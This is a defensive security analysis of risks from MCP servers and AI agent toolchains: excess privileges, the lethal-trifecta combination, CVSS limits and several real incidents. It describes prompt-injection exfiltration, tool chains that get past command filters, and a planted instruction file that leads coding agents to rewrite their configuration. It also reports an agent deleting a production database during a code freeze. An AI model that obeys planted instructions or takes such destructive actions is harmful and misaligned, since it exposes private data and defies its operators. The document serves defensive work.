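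Having a good reason to grant a permission doesn't reduce what an attacker could do with it. If a backup server and a forgotten test server can both read every customer file, the attacker impact is the same. The reason does affect the repair, because the team can delete the test server's access but has to protect the backup server in other ways, such as running only reviewed versions or keeping untrusted text away from the agent that uses it.

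An agent may also need a right only at certain times. For example, an agent that changes a production database during a release doesn't need that right during a code freeze. Bühler and colleagues cite an incident at Replit, a coding platform, in which a coding agent deleted a live production database during a freeze. The agent had access to the database and was confused by empty inputs. No attacker was involved, but one who controlled the agent could have done the same. MITRE ATT&CK suggests that organisations that grant temporary access consider requiring manual approval each time someone raises their rights.

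#### Comparing granted and needed rights

A server's excess rights are those it has but doesn't need for its job. For example, the `diskCleaner` server from the earlier configuration file starts with `sudo`, but its only job might be to delete build logs more than 30 days old from one folder.

| Right | Granted | Needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The whole machine, as root | Delete old logs in one folder | Create an account that can change only that folder, and remove `sudo` |
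| Network | Any address | None | Block outgoing connections |
| Tools | Delete any path that the agent names | Delete logs over 30 days old | Fix the folder and age limit in the server's code |
| Autonomy | Always allowed | Run once a night | Let a scheduler start the job without the agent |

After these repairs, even a malicious update could delete only build logs. The last row is easy to overlook. If a task is the same every night, nobody needs to give an agent permission to do it.

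A team can test its list of needed rights by running the server with only those rights for a normal working period. If something fails, the team can restore the missing right and record the reason. Rare jobs, such as a year-end report, may not run during the test, so the developer should also review the list. A log of past use has the same weakness, since a right nobody used last month may still be needed.

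#### Generating and enforcing permission lists

Bühler and colleagues automated much of this comparison. In their system, AgentBound, each server has a manifest, which is a short file listing the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. A language model drafts the manifest five times from the server's code and documentation, and a second model combines the drafts into one.

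The researchers asked the servers' developers to check whether 96 manifests were correct. About 74% of the requests got no reply. Developers accepted 17 manifests and rejected four, which appears to be the basis for the reported 80.9% accuracy. One developer pointed out that a server didn't need to read files because it only called outside services. Another said that a server should be able to read only the environment variables it uses, not all of them.

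Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 capability decisions, or 96.5%. That figure makes the task look easier than it is, because most servers need only a few capabilities, so an empty manifest would also agree on most decisions. By a stricter measure, 28 of the 48 manifests matched exactly. Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities that the generator left out. If the manifests were enforced, such an omission would probably break part of the server, which a user would notice sooner than an unnecessary permission.

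AgentBound enforces a manifest by running the server in a container that starts with no rights. The user then approves specific folders, variables and network addresses within the limits of the manifest. In one test, a malicious server stole an SSH key when it ran without the container. With network access blocked, it could read the key but couldn't send it anywhere. With file access restricted as well, it couldn't read the key. The container added less than a millisecond to a typical operation and up to about 400 milliseconds to a server's startup.

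AgentBound also blocked two servers that secretly switched to an attacker's network address. It couldn't stop a poisoned tool description that told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfer tool was allowed to make transfers. It also couldn't stop an attack that inserted commands into a server's database query. The container had to allow the database connection because the server needed it, so only narrower permissions on the database account could have limited the damage.

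## Combinations of signals and what single signals miss

After checking each server's transport, keys and privileges, a team has to combine several findings per server into one ranking. The same finding often adds more danger on one server than on another. An attack may need several conditions at once, so one missing condition blocks it. Other conditions multiply what an attacker can reach after getting in. Giving each finding points and adding them up misses these differences, because it assumes a finding adds the same danger on every server.

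### Two sums that put the wrong server first

Suppose a team gives 3 points to each of four findings. All the values below are invented.

| Finding | Repair server | Export server |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the internet | 3 | 3 |
| No login | 0 | 3 |
| Runs any command | 3 | 0 |
| Administrator rights | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **6** |
| Loss if an attacker gets in | 100 | 60 |

The repair server comes first, but its login works. A stranger gets nothing from it, while the same stranger can download every customer record from the export server. For this attacker, internet access and a missing login act as switches, worth 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying them by the loss reverses the order:

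- Repair server: 1 × 0 × 100 = 0
- Export server: 1 × 1 × 60 = 60

The zero applies only to someone without a credential. For an attacker who has stolen one, the repair server scores 100, so the team should repeat the calculation for each starting position it considers plausible.

Adding up points for each signal can also understate how much an attacker could reach. A scheduler and a report writer, neither of which requires a login, run in a cluster of 40 services, each worth 10 to an attacker. The scheduler has a tool that runs any command (3 points) and rights over the whole cluster (3 points). The report writer has the same kind of tool (3 points), a key to one other service (3 points) and write access to a shared folder (2 points). Addition ranks the report writer first, by 8 to 6. But an attacker on the scheduler can control all 40 services, worth 400 in total, while an attacker on the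 report writer gets two services, worth 20, and the folder. The ranking would be right only if the folder were worth more than 380.

In the reach graph, the key is an edge to one service, while the cluster-wide rights are edges to every service. A fixed number of points can't represent both, because the value of the rights depends on the size of the cluster.

### Exploitable misconfiguration

Microsoft's "exploitable misconfiguration" has two conditions, public exposure and weak or missing authentication and authorisation, which work like these switches. Together, they give a stranger a practical way in, often without any complex technique. The definition doesn't include the size of the loss, so a team can use it to identify an open path but not to decide how high to rank it.

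According to Microsoft, misconfigurations account for more than half of the successful attacks on cloud workloads that its Defender for Cloud detects. Microsoft doesn't publish the count or explain how it assigned causes, and the figure isn't specific to AI. The figure is a reason to look for misconfigurations, but a team can't use it to decide how many points to give one.

#### Mage AI

Mage AI is an open-source platform for building and running data and AI pipelines. Microsoft studied what happened when people installed it with the project's official package for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a cluster of machines. Four conditions met in the default installation:

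1. A load balancer gave the web interface an address on the internet.
2. The interface had no login.
3. Visitors could run shell commands through the interface.
4. The commands ran under a service account with roles that amounted to administrator rights over the whole cluster.

Anyone who found the address could therefore take over the cluster. Microsoft saw this setup in real deployments and reports that attackers exploited it. After Microsoft notified Mage AI of the problem, the project enabled authentication by default.

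| Single change | Effect on a stranger on the internet | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Require a login | Can't reach the shell | A stolen password still opens the whole cluster |
| Keep the address private | Can't reach the interface | Anyone on the internal network can still take over the cluster |
| Remove the shell feature | Can't type commands directly | Pipelines run code that users write, so another route may exist |
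| Narrow the service account's rights | Can still run commands | The application's own data and keys |

Requiring a login, as Mage AI did, would have kept strangers out. Keeping the address private would have too, but anyone who later changed the network setting could undo that protection, as with kagent and AutoGen Studio. Narrowing the account's rights would not have kept attackers out, but of the four changes it best limits what someone with a password can do.

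With 3 points for each condition, the installation would have scored 12 before the login was added and 9 after, a small drop even though the repair closed the path. A new default may also not change existing installations, so a team should test the copy it is running.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Mage AI's four conditions belonged to one application, but an agent can also form a dangerous combination from tools written by different people who didn't know about one another. The best-known combination, which Willison (2025) named in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an ability to communicate externally. An attacker plants instructions in the content, and the agent follows them and sends the private data out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing, because the attacker then has nothing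 to steal, no way to instruct the agent or no way to receive the data.

The outward channel is the easiest part to overlook. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link the agent offers the user to click. One tool can also supply more than one part of the combination. An inbox, for example, accepts text from anyone and usually holds private messages. GitHub's MCP server supplied all three parts, since it could read public issues, read private repositories and publish pull requests.

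The support assistant in the earlier reach graph also has all three parts: customers' comments, the orders database and outgoing email. Its configuration file entry needs no open port or `sudo`. The comment field had an impact of 70 in that graph, with 30 for reading orders and 40 for sending email. If the team removes the email tool, the simple sum is still 30 because the agent can read orders, but the customer who planted the comment would never see those orders. For an attacker who can only plant text, a team should therefore count the value of reading data only when the same agent can also send it out. The comment field's impact then falls to 0, as long as the agent has no other outward channel. This condition doesn't apply to the employee who copies the database password, because that person reads the orders directly.

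Willison points out that vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave, which they can't do for users who combine tools themselves. He also distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

A malicious server can supply the untrusted content itself, as in the WhatsApp demonstration the NSA describes. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) shows a weather server using the same kind of attack on a banking server.

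#### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should run only with supervision, such as human approval. Property C is broader than Willison's outward channel, so an agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete production data breaks Meta's rule even if it can't send anything out.

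Meta's main example is an email assistant, which a developer could make safer in three ways. It could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. An agent may also change configuration during a session, for instance by researching on the web without access to private data, then permanently losing its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The loss must be permanent because any instructions the agent picked up on the web remain in its context.

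Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. Anthropic found that users approve 93% of prompts, so unread approvals are a practical concern. An agent that has all three properties and relies on approval should rank above one that lacks a property.

The rule also means that a team can't score a new server until it knows which agent will use it. A tool that fetches web pages adds little risk to an agent with no private data, but it completes the combination in an agent that already reads customer records and sends email.

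### How often servers supply these combinations

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) counted the parts of the data-theft combination across 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three reviewers checked the results. In total, 5,666 tools looked risky from their descriptions, but only 1,062 (8.7% of all the tools) showed a risky ability when the researchers ran them in the code editor Cursor.

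| Ability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Only two servers can do all three, so a team that checks servers one at a time would almost never find the combination. But a user can create it by connecting several servers. Three servers chosen at random from the 1,360 would have all three abilities between them about 1% of the time, and ten servers would about 21% of the time. The real share could be much higher, because people don't choose at random, and web access, files and email are a natural set for office work. The counts are probably also low because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get.

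Zhao and colleagues then built ten combinations from popular tools and tested each one ten times, with Cursor set to run without approvals. Nine combinations leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. A combination of web, file and email tools leaked in eight of its ten trials. One combination never leaked because its tools were so unrelated that the model didn't connect them.

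In a further test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most attempts. All four are now old models. The result could also depend on the host application. With one version of the planted text, GPT-4.1 leaked data in four of five trials in OpenAI's Codex and in none in Cursor. These results concern how likely an attack is to succeed, not what the attacker could reach.

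#### Chains inside a single server

A single server can also contain a dangerous chain of tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. A language model proposed ways one tool's output or side effects could feed into another, and fixed rules discarded implausible chains. The system produced 27,123 reports of possible weaknesses, of which 8,422 (31%) needed more than one tool.

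That 31% is a share of unconfirmed reports, not of servers. The researchers then tried to reproduce every report from a sample of 100 servers on an isolated machine. They confirmed 19 of 20 chains, on nine of the servers. When they repeated the 19 tests with only the last tool in each chain, none produced the harmful effect, so a reviewer who checked only that tool could have approved it each time.

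In one case, a tool for running commands refused dangerous ones but didn't check the contents of files. A second tool could write files, so a caller could combine them to get past the check. In another case, a browser server's navigation, clicking and upload tools could together send a local file to an attacker's website. The maintainers first called a report of this problem out of scope, then fixed the upload tool about two weeks later.

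Nine servers in 100 is probably an undercount. A version of the system with fewer filters confirmed eight more chains in the same sample, but also produced many more false reports. In addition, none of the sample's chain reports came from servers with 50 or more tools, which produced 31% of chain reports overall. Zha and colleagues' nine in 100 doesn't conflict with Zhao and colleagues' two in 1,360, because the first study looked for any harmful effect, including running commands, and the second looked only for data theft.

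#### The 92% figure

The most widely repeated number comes from the security company Pynt. In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef checked whether each setup had a sensitive capability and whether it processed input from an untrusted source. *MCP Poses Security Risks* reports that 72% had a sensitive capability, 13% accepted untrusted input and 9% met both conditions, which made them high-risk. Yosef then estimated how the risk grows as a user connects more servers, but didn't disclose the formula.

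The estimates need some further assumption. A set of servers can have both properties only if at least one server accepts untrusted input. If 13% of servers do, the probability that a random set of *n* servers has both properties is at most 1 − 0.87ⁿ.

| Servers | Yosef's high-risk estimate | Chance that a random set accepts any untrusted input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 13% |
| 2 | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 52% | 34% |
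| 5 | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% |

From two servers upwards, the estimate is higher than random choice would allow. Yosef may have modelled the sets that people use, or counted risky combinations differently, but nobody can tell without the formula. VentureBeat overstated the result when it wrote that ten servers create "a 92% probability of exploitation". The study estimated how many setups have a dangerous combination, not how many an attacker will exploit.

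It is reasonable to rate an agent as riskier when it has more servers, since adding a server can supply a missing part of an attack and never removes one. Tools that act on the outside world also seem to be spreading. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein in which their share of tool use rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Weaknesses in server code tend to occur together, according to *MCP-in-SoS* (2026). But the studies don't support a fixed penalty per server. For example, ten servers that all read the same public weather data are safer than three that handle web pages, files and email.

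### Cases that the three headline signals miss

Network transport, exposed keys and elevated privileges all describe a configuration at one moment. Two attacks show what that leaves out.

#### postmark-mcp

The email package postmark-mcp began copying users' messages to an outside address in version 1.0.16. This required no change to a user's configuration. Both before and after the update, the entry could have been a stdio server with an email key and no `sudo`, just like the entry for a legitimate email server. The package needed to send email to do its job, so even a strict comparison of granted and needed rights would have found no excess rights.

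Postmark, the email company whose name the package used, had nothing to do with it and had never published an MCP server on npm, the registry that hosted it. The package's fifteen harmless versions may all have appeared within two days, since The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September. If both dates are right, a rule against packages less than a month old would have stopped it, but a check for a long version history would not.

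Reports of the package's popularity also need careful reading. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, reported 1,500 downloads a week, but The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643. The two figures are consistent with a package that was available for little more than a week.

A search for CVEs would have found nothing, as Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) lists none. Databases of malicious packages did identify the version to remove, but OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) appeared on 26 September, nine days after the release, and the package had been copying email in the meantime. Koi noticed the package because its behaviour changed between versions.

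#### A planted instruction file

*Markdown Is the New Executable*, published by Forever Security in October 2026, describes an attack that began without an MCP entry. The company reports that it stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The instruction to install it came from a plain-text file in the user's Downloads folder. The file was designed to make the agent rewrite its own configuration, which would have let the attacker run code on the machine or take over the user's account.

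Two ordinary behaviours made this attack possible. Coding agents read instruction files in the folder where they start and treat them as the user's wishes, and a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Operating systems block unknown programs that arrive this way but not text files, so nothing stops an instruction file before an agent reads it. Forever Security reproduced the attack with both Codex and Claude Code.

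Nobody at the customer knew how the file had arrived. The researchers showed that a website could have put it there, but did not trace it to one. The company also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. A customer may have thousands of machines, so this doesn't mean that half of all machines are open to the attack.

A scan for headline signals the day before would have found nothing. The folder contained no server, key or start command, and the agent's configuration was still clean. A suspicious entry would have appeared in the configuration only after the agent had followed the attacker's instructions.

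### Provenance, unannounced change and untrusted input

These cases call for three further signals.

| Signal | What to record | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Who publishes each server, and whether the company it names links to it | An unknown publisher makes malicious code more likely |
| Unannounced change | Each package's version, its list of tools, and copies of configuration and instruction files | The old rank no longer holds until someone reviews the change |
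| Untrusted input | Every tool, server and folder that can bring outsiders' text to the agent | May complete a combination with private data and a way out |

Checking provenance would have been enough to reject postmark-mcp, because Postmark's own site didn't offer it. After the attack, Koi advised users to confirm that each server comes from an official repository, review its source code and check every update, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. If the publisher is unknown, a team should estimate the impact from everything the server's account and tokens allow it to do.

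A known publisher doesn't make an agent safe. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) tested a defence that checks a release's signature to confirm its source and pins its version. In 3 of 15 runs with a harmless release, the agent itself still forwarded protected data, because the defence didn't control where the agent sent its results.

Pinning a package to a version helps against a malicious update. An entry that names a package without a version may run new code the next time the host starts it, even though the file hasn't changed. An entry that ends in `@1.0.15` keeps running the reviewed code until someone edits the line. The team also misses security fixes this way, so it needs to review new versions regularly. Most changes will be harmless, and a team that can't read them all should start with servers that handle private data or can run commands.

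Untrusted input is harder to record because much of it never appears in an MCP file. A team has to ask which inboxes, web pages, comment fields and shared folders an agent reads, and where users start it. Relatively few servers bring in outside text (9% in Zhao and colleagues' census and 13% in Yosef's), but one such server is enough to expose every other tool the agent can use. The team should therefore record this signal for the agent as a whole and recalculate its rank whenever someone connects a new source.

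## What CVSS measures and where it fails for configuration

Vulnerability scanners report Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores for some exposures. Each score rates the severity of one vulnerability from 0 to 10. The score leaves out most of what determines the impact an attacker could have, so a team can't rely on it to rank its whole list, even though that would save a lot of work.

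### The four metric groups

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the specification from the US non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, sorts the metrics into four groups.

| Group | What it describes | Who usually supplies it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | How an attacker could exploit the flaw and what a successful attack would do | The product's vendor or another analyst | Sets the starting score |
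| Threat | Whether attackers have used the flaw, or exploit code exists | The organisation using the product | Can lower it |
| Environmental | Local protections and the importance of the affected system | The organisation using the product | Can raise or lower it |
| Supplemental | Further facts, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack | The vendor or another analyst | None |

Five of the 11 base metrics describe the attack: where the attacker must be, which defences the attacker must get past, what conditions the attack depends on, what privileges the attacker needs and whether another person has to do something. The other six rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, once for the vulnerable system and once for any systems beyond it.

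The CVSS base metrics describe a flaw the same way wherever it occurs. If an attack works only with a certain setting, FIRST tells analysts to assume the system has that setting. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity, not risk.

Any threat or environmental metric left blank takes its worst value, so a flaw with no threat information is scored as if attackers were already using it. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, fewer than 6% of known vulnerabilities have working exploits. FIRST labels a score CVSS-B if it uses only base metrics, and CVSS-BTE if it also uses threat and environmental metrics. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

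### Working out a 9.8

CVSS version 4.0 is hard to calculate by hand. Version 3.1 uses a formula, but for 4.0 the designers sorted about 15 million combinations of metrics into 270 groups, asked experts to compare them and put the results in a lookup table.

Suppose a flaw in an MCP server lets anyone who can contact it over a network take full control without logging in. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list the number that goes with each choice:

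| Metric | Choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | High for each | 0.56 each |

An eighth metric, scope, records whether the attack affects anything outside the vulnerable component's security authority. Here it doesn't, so NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* give the score in four steps:

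1. Combined impact = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148
2. Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
4. Base score = 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8

The constants in the CVSS equation have no meaning of their own. Mell and colleagues explain that experts first assigned severity levels to a set of real vulnerabilities, and mathematicians then looked for an equation that reproduced those levels. A 9.8 is therefore more severe than a 4.9, but not twice as severe.

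#### The same score on two machines

One copy of this server runs on a demo machine that holds fake data and is deleted every night. Another runs on a machine that holds the keys to the company's production systems. Both copies score 9.8 because nothing in the calculation describes the machine. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* explains that the base score assumes a reasonable worst case across different deployments.

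The environmental metrics let the team rate how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter on each machine. In version 3.1, a low rating halves an impact value and a high rating multiplies it by 1.5.

- **Demo machine, all three rated low:** the combined impact falls to 1 − (1 − 0.28)³ = 0.6268, and the score to 8.0.
- **Machine with production keys, all three rated high:** the score stays at 9.8, because the formula caps the combined impact at 0.915 and it was already 0.9148.

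Even after this adjustment, the disposable machine scores "high", less than two points below the machine that could open up the whole company.

### Five objections to using CVSS for configuration

#### Most settings have no CVE

A scanner usually finds a CVSS score by looking up a CVE, and a password in a shared folder doesn't have one. A risky behaviour may also lack a CVE because the product's maker considers it intended. The Model Context Protocol project obtains CVEs as part of handling security reports, but it keeps a list of intentional behaviours that it doesn't accept as vulnerabilities, so those behaviours are unlikely to get a CVE from the project.

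The CVSS formula doesn't require a CVE. FIRST expects many kinds of people to assess vulnerabilities, so a team could fill in the metrics for a server with its login disabled. Some of the guidance also applies to configuration. Under that guidance, analysts should treat an unchanged default password much like a hard-coded one, which usually means that the attacker needs no privileges.

A home-made score fills the gap in the list, but it lacks the main advantage of a published score, a single assessment that vendors, customers and researchers all refer to. Every open server that can run commands would also get about the same score, 9.8. NIST published a separate system, CCSS, for scoring settings.

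#### Base scores ignore the deployment

FIRST agrees with this objection and advises organisations in its consumer guide not to manage vulnerabilities by base scores alone. The environmental metrics exist to correct those scores, and two examples in the specification closely resemble toolchain exposures. In one, a product normally requires administrator rights to use a certain function, but a company's installation grants those rights without a login. The analyst changes "privileges required" from high to none, which raises the score. In the other, a service normally runs as an administrator, but the company runs it with reduced rights, so the analyst lowers the impact rating.

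Environmental metrics can also correct a bad ranking. Suppose another flaw lets a stranger read every record on a customer database server but change nothing. Its version 3.1 base score is 7.5, below the demo machine's 9.8. If the team rates the confidentiality of the customer records as high, the score rises to 9.3, above the demo machine's adjusted score of 8.0.

Few organisations seem to do this. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* (2023) says organisations rarely take the extra steps. Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed* cites experts who think most organisations focus on the base score. FIRST's consumer guide calls scores that add only environmental metrics "rare". These are practitioners' impressions, not measurements, and Tenable and Synack both sell security services. But the three sources agree, and the guide gives a plausible reason, which is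 that organisations have to produce the environmental data themselves, usually from an asset inventory. MCP servers are often missing from those inventories.

Ranking by base score also puts too many findings near the top. According to Synack, more than half of the roughly 25,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2022 had a base score of high or critical.

Teams that do adjust their scores may be surprised by how little one change matters. The consumer guide works through a flaw with a version 4.0 base score of 9.3:

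| Local conditions | Score |
|---|---|
| None recorded | 9.3 |
| A firewall limits attacks to the adjacent network | 8.7 |
| An attacker can reach the system only from its own console | 8.6 |
| Firewall, plus an intrusion prevention system that recognises the attack | 7.7 |
| Both of those, plus limited running times and access only for administrators | 7.3 |
| All of those, and only a proof-of-concept exploit is known | 6.4 |

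Restricting access to a service from the whole internet to a single machine removes almost every possible attacker, but lowers this score by only 0.7. Combining several protections lowers it much more, and the guide's most protected example scores 0.1.

The adjustments also depend on knowing who can reach the system. The guide suggests treating a web server as local if it listens only on 127.0.0.1 and administrators use it through a remote desktop. That would have been wrong for MCP Inspector on a developer's laptop, where a malicious website could send requests to it through the browser.

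#### Impact on other systems is coarse

In version 3.1, the only way to record that a server's keys open other systems is to mark the scope as "changed". For the flaw that scored 9.8, that raises the score to 10.0, whether the attacker reaches one other system or forty.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* partly addresses this objection by replacing scope with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and subsequent systems. An analyst can now record that a flaw exposes all the data in a connected database but does no harm to the vulnerable server.

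Each rating in the base score can still only be none, low or high. In the earlier cluster example, the scheduler could control 40 services and the report writer had a key to one. Both could receive "high" ratings for subsequent systems, because CVSS has no field for the number of systems. The vendor who scores the server's code also can't know which keys each customer will give the server. The customer can change the ratings, but only after tracing what those keys open.

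CVSS has a supplemental metric that resembles attacker impact, called value density, which records whether a single attack would give control of few resources or many. FIRST contrasts a flaw in one email client with a flaw in a central email server. But like all supplemental metrics, value density has no effect on the score.

#### Attackers combine weaknesses

Suppose an agent's management server has two flaws with these version 3.1 base scores:

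| Flaw | Vendor's assumption | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the network can read the server's log | The log contains little of value | 5.3 |
| An administrator of the application can take full control of the machine | The attacker already has an administrator's password | 7.2 |

At one company, a forgotten debugging line prints the administrator's password to the log. A stranger can read the log, sign in and take over the machine. The stranger starts with no credential and ends with full control, just as with the flaw that scored 9.8. Neither score reflects this, and the debugging line has no score. FIRST deliberately keeps the privileges-required rating independent of how an attacker obtained a credential. That makes sense for rating a flaw in isolation, but it leaves out exposed keys.

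The CVSS user guide has a section on vulnerability chaining, and an analyst could score the two flaws and the password as one attack, which would give 9.8. But someone has to find the chain first. A reach graph can reveal it if the team has recorded what the log contains.

#### Scorers can disagree

Mell and colleagues tested whether the CVSS version 3 formula matches expert opinion. Twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS compared 66 combinations of metric values, which together describe 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US national database. The researchers merged the experts' answers by a voting method, then adjusted the formula's scores as little as possible to make them fully consistent with the merged answers. The adjusted scores differed from the originals by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

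This is good evidence that the formula reflects its maintainers' judgement. But the experts compared combinations of values that were already filled in, so the study didn't test whether two analysts examining the same flaw would choose the same values. A disagreement at that stage can move the score much further.

Prompt injection leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Suppose an attacker's text in a customer comment makes an agent run a command that takes over an engineer's machine. Three analysts could reasonably score the flaw in different ways:

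| Interpretation | Attack vector | User interaction | Version 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends the comment over the network, and the agent acts without help | Network | None | 9.8 |
| An engineer first has to ask the agent to read the comment | Network | Required | 8.8 |
| The comment is like a malicious document that someone opens on their own machine | Local | Required | 7.8 |

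The third interpretation follows FIRST, whose examples of local attacks include tricking a user into opening a malicious document. The two-point range is about 15 times the formula's average error.

FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the vector string, which lists the value chosen for every metric. Readers can then see where two analysts differ, though not which is right. A team can avoid this disagreement by checking who can write comments in its own system and whether its agent reads them unprompted.

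### The dispute over stdio commands

Whether a behaviour gets a CVE can depend on who is asked to accept it as a flaw. In April 2026, Anthropic and the security company OX Security disagreed over how MCP starts local servers.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argues that MCP has a systemic vulnerability because its official software kits run any command they receive for starting a stdio server. The command runs even if it doesn't start an MCP server, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that supports OX and promotes its author's own security product. OX found applications that let outsiders supply the command, for instance through a web interface, and ran commands on six live platforms. It also found over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable.

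Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out that most of what is known about Anthropic's reasoning comes from OX. In the reply that OX published, Anthropic described the design as "a secure default". OX says Anthropic considers developers responsible for checking any input that reaches the command.

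#### The case for each side

Anthropic's position is strongest for a developer's own machine. A stdio entry is meant to start a program, and someone who can edit the developer's configuration file can often run programs there anyway. The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two toolkits that support MCP, gave OX similar answers. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that the security company ARMO compared starting a stdio server to running `npm install`, which also runs other people's code. ARMO concluded that teams should vet MCP servers as they vet software packages. Patch Day Alert sides with OX.

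The argument is weaker for a web application, where a visitor may supply a command that runs on the company's machine. OX found this mistake in many products. Flowise, a tool for building agents, tried to prevent it by allowing only certain commands, but OX got past the filter by using an option of a permitted program. In comments to SecurityWeek, OX called leaving all of the security to downstream developers a structural failure.

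OX proposed four changes: start only servers described in a manifest, block high-risk programs by default, make developers opt in before they use variable arguments, and require marketplaces to verify signed manifests. The Flowise result weakens the case for blocking high-risk programs, since this offers little protection if a permitted program can start others. Better marketplace checks might help with a different problem, since nine of the 11 marketplaces OX tested accepted its harmless imitation of a malicious server.

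The evidence supports OX's claim that developers often get this wrong, and a safer default would probably have prevented some of the flaws. It also supports Anthropic's view that the danger depends on how an application uses stdio, because the same function is harmless if only the machine's owner can choose the command. Anthropic had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body by the time of the dispute, according to *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* (Tom's Hardware).

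#### Which products received CVEs

OX Security lists CVEs for ten products built on MCP. It rates Upsonic's flaw as high and all the others as critical.

| Product | CVE | How an attacker could get a command to run | Status in OX's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Through the user interface | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Through a configuration, after logging in | Patched |
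| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Through the user interface, without a login | Reported |
| Fay Framework | CVE-2026-30618 | Through the web interface, without a login | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Through the user interface, after registering an account | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Through the user interface, without a login | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Through the user interface, without a login | Reported |
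| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | By getting past a list of allowed commands | Warning |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Through prompt injection, with no click by the user | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | By intercepting traffic and changing the transport type | Patched |

The list gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number, so a team should check both products' own advisories before searching for it.

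OX also considers the code editor Cursor and Google's Gemini-CLI vulnerable, but neither has an entry. According to replies reproduced by flyingpenguin, Cursor's makers consider the behaviour intended because the user must accept a change to the configuration file. Google called it a known issue with no CVE and no fix planned soon. A team that sorts by CVSS score would therefore see Windsurf on its list but not Gemini-CLI. The team also needs to search its own applications for any place where someone other than the machine's owner can set a start command.

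Bisheng's entry shows how much a setting can affect the score of even a catalogued flaw. The attacker has to log in, but anyone can register. FIRST generally doesn't count a self-registered account as a required privilege, so an analyst could score the flaw as if no login were needed. A company that closed registration would have good reason to lower its own score.

### NIST stops scoring every CVE

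Many teams get their scores from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. NIST used to aim to analyse every CVE and add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. On 15 April 2026, it began prioritising CVEs that meet certain criteria (NIST, 2026). The others still appear in the database, but they are labelled "Lowest Priority" and have no date for analysis.

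CVE submissions have grown faster than NIST can process them. They rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but a backlog that began in early 2024 kept growing. NIST has moved the backlogged CVEs published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

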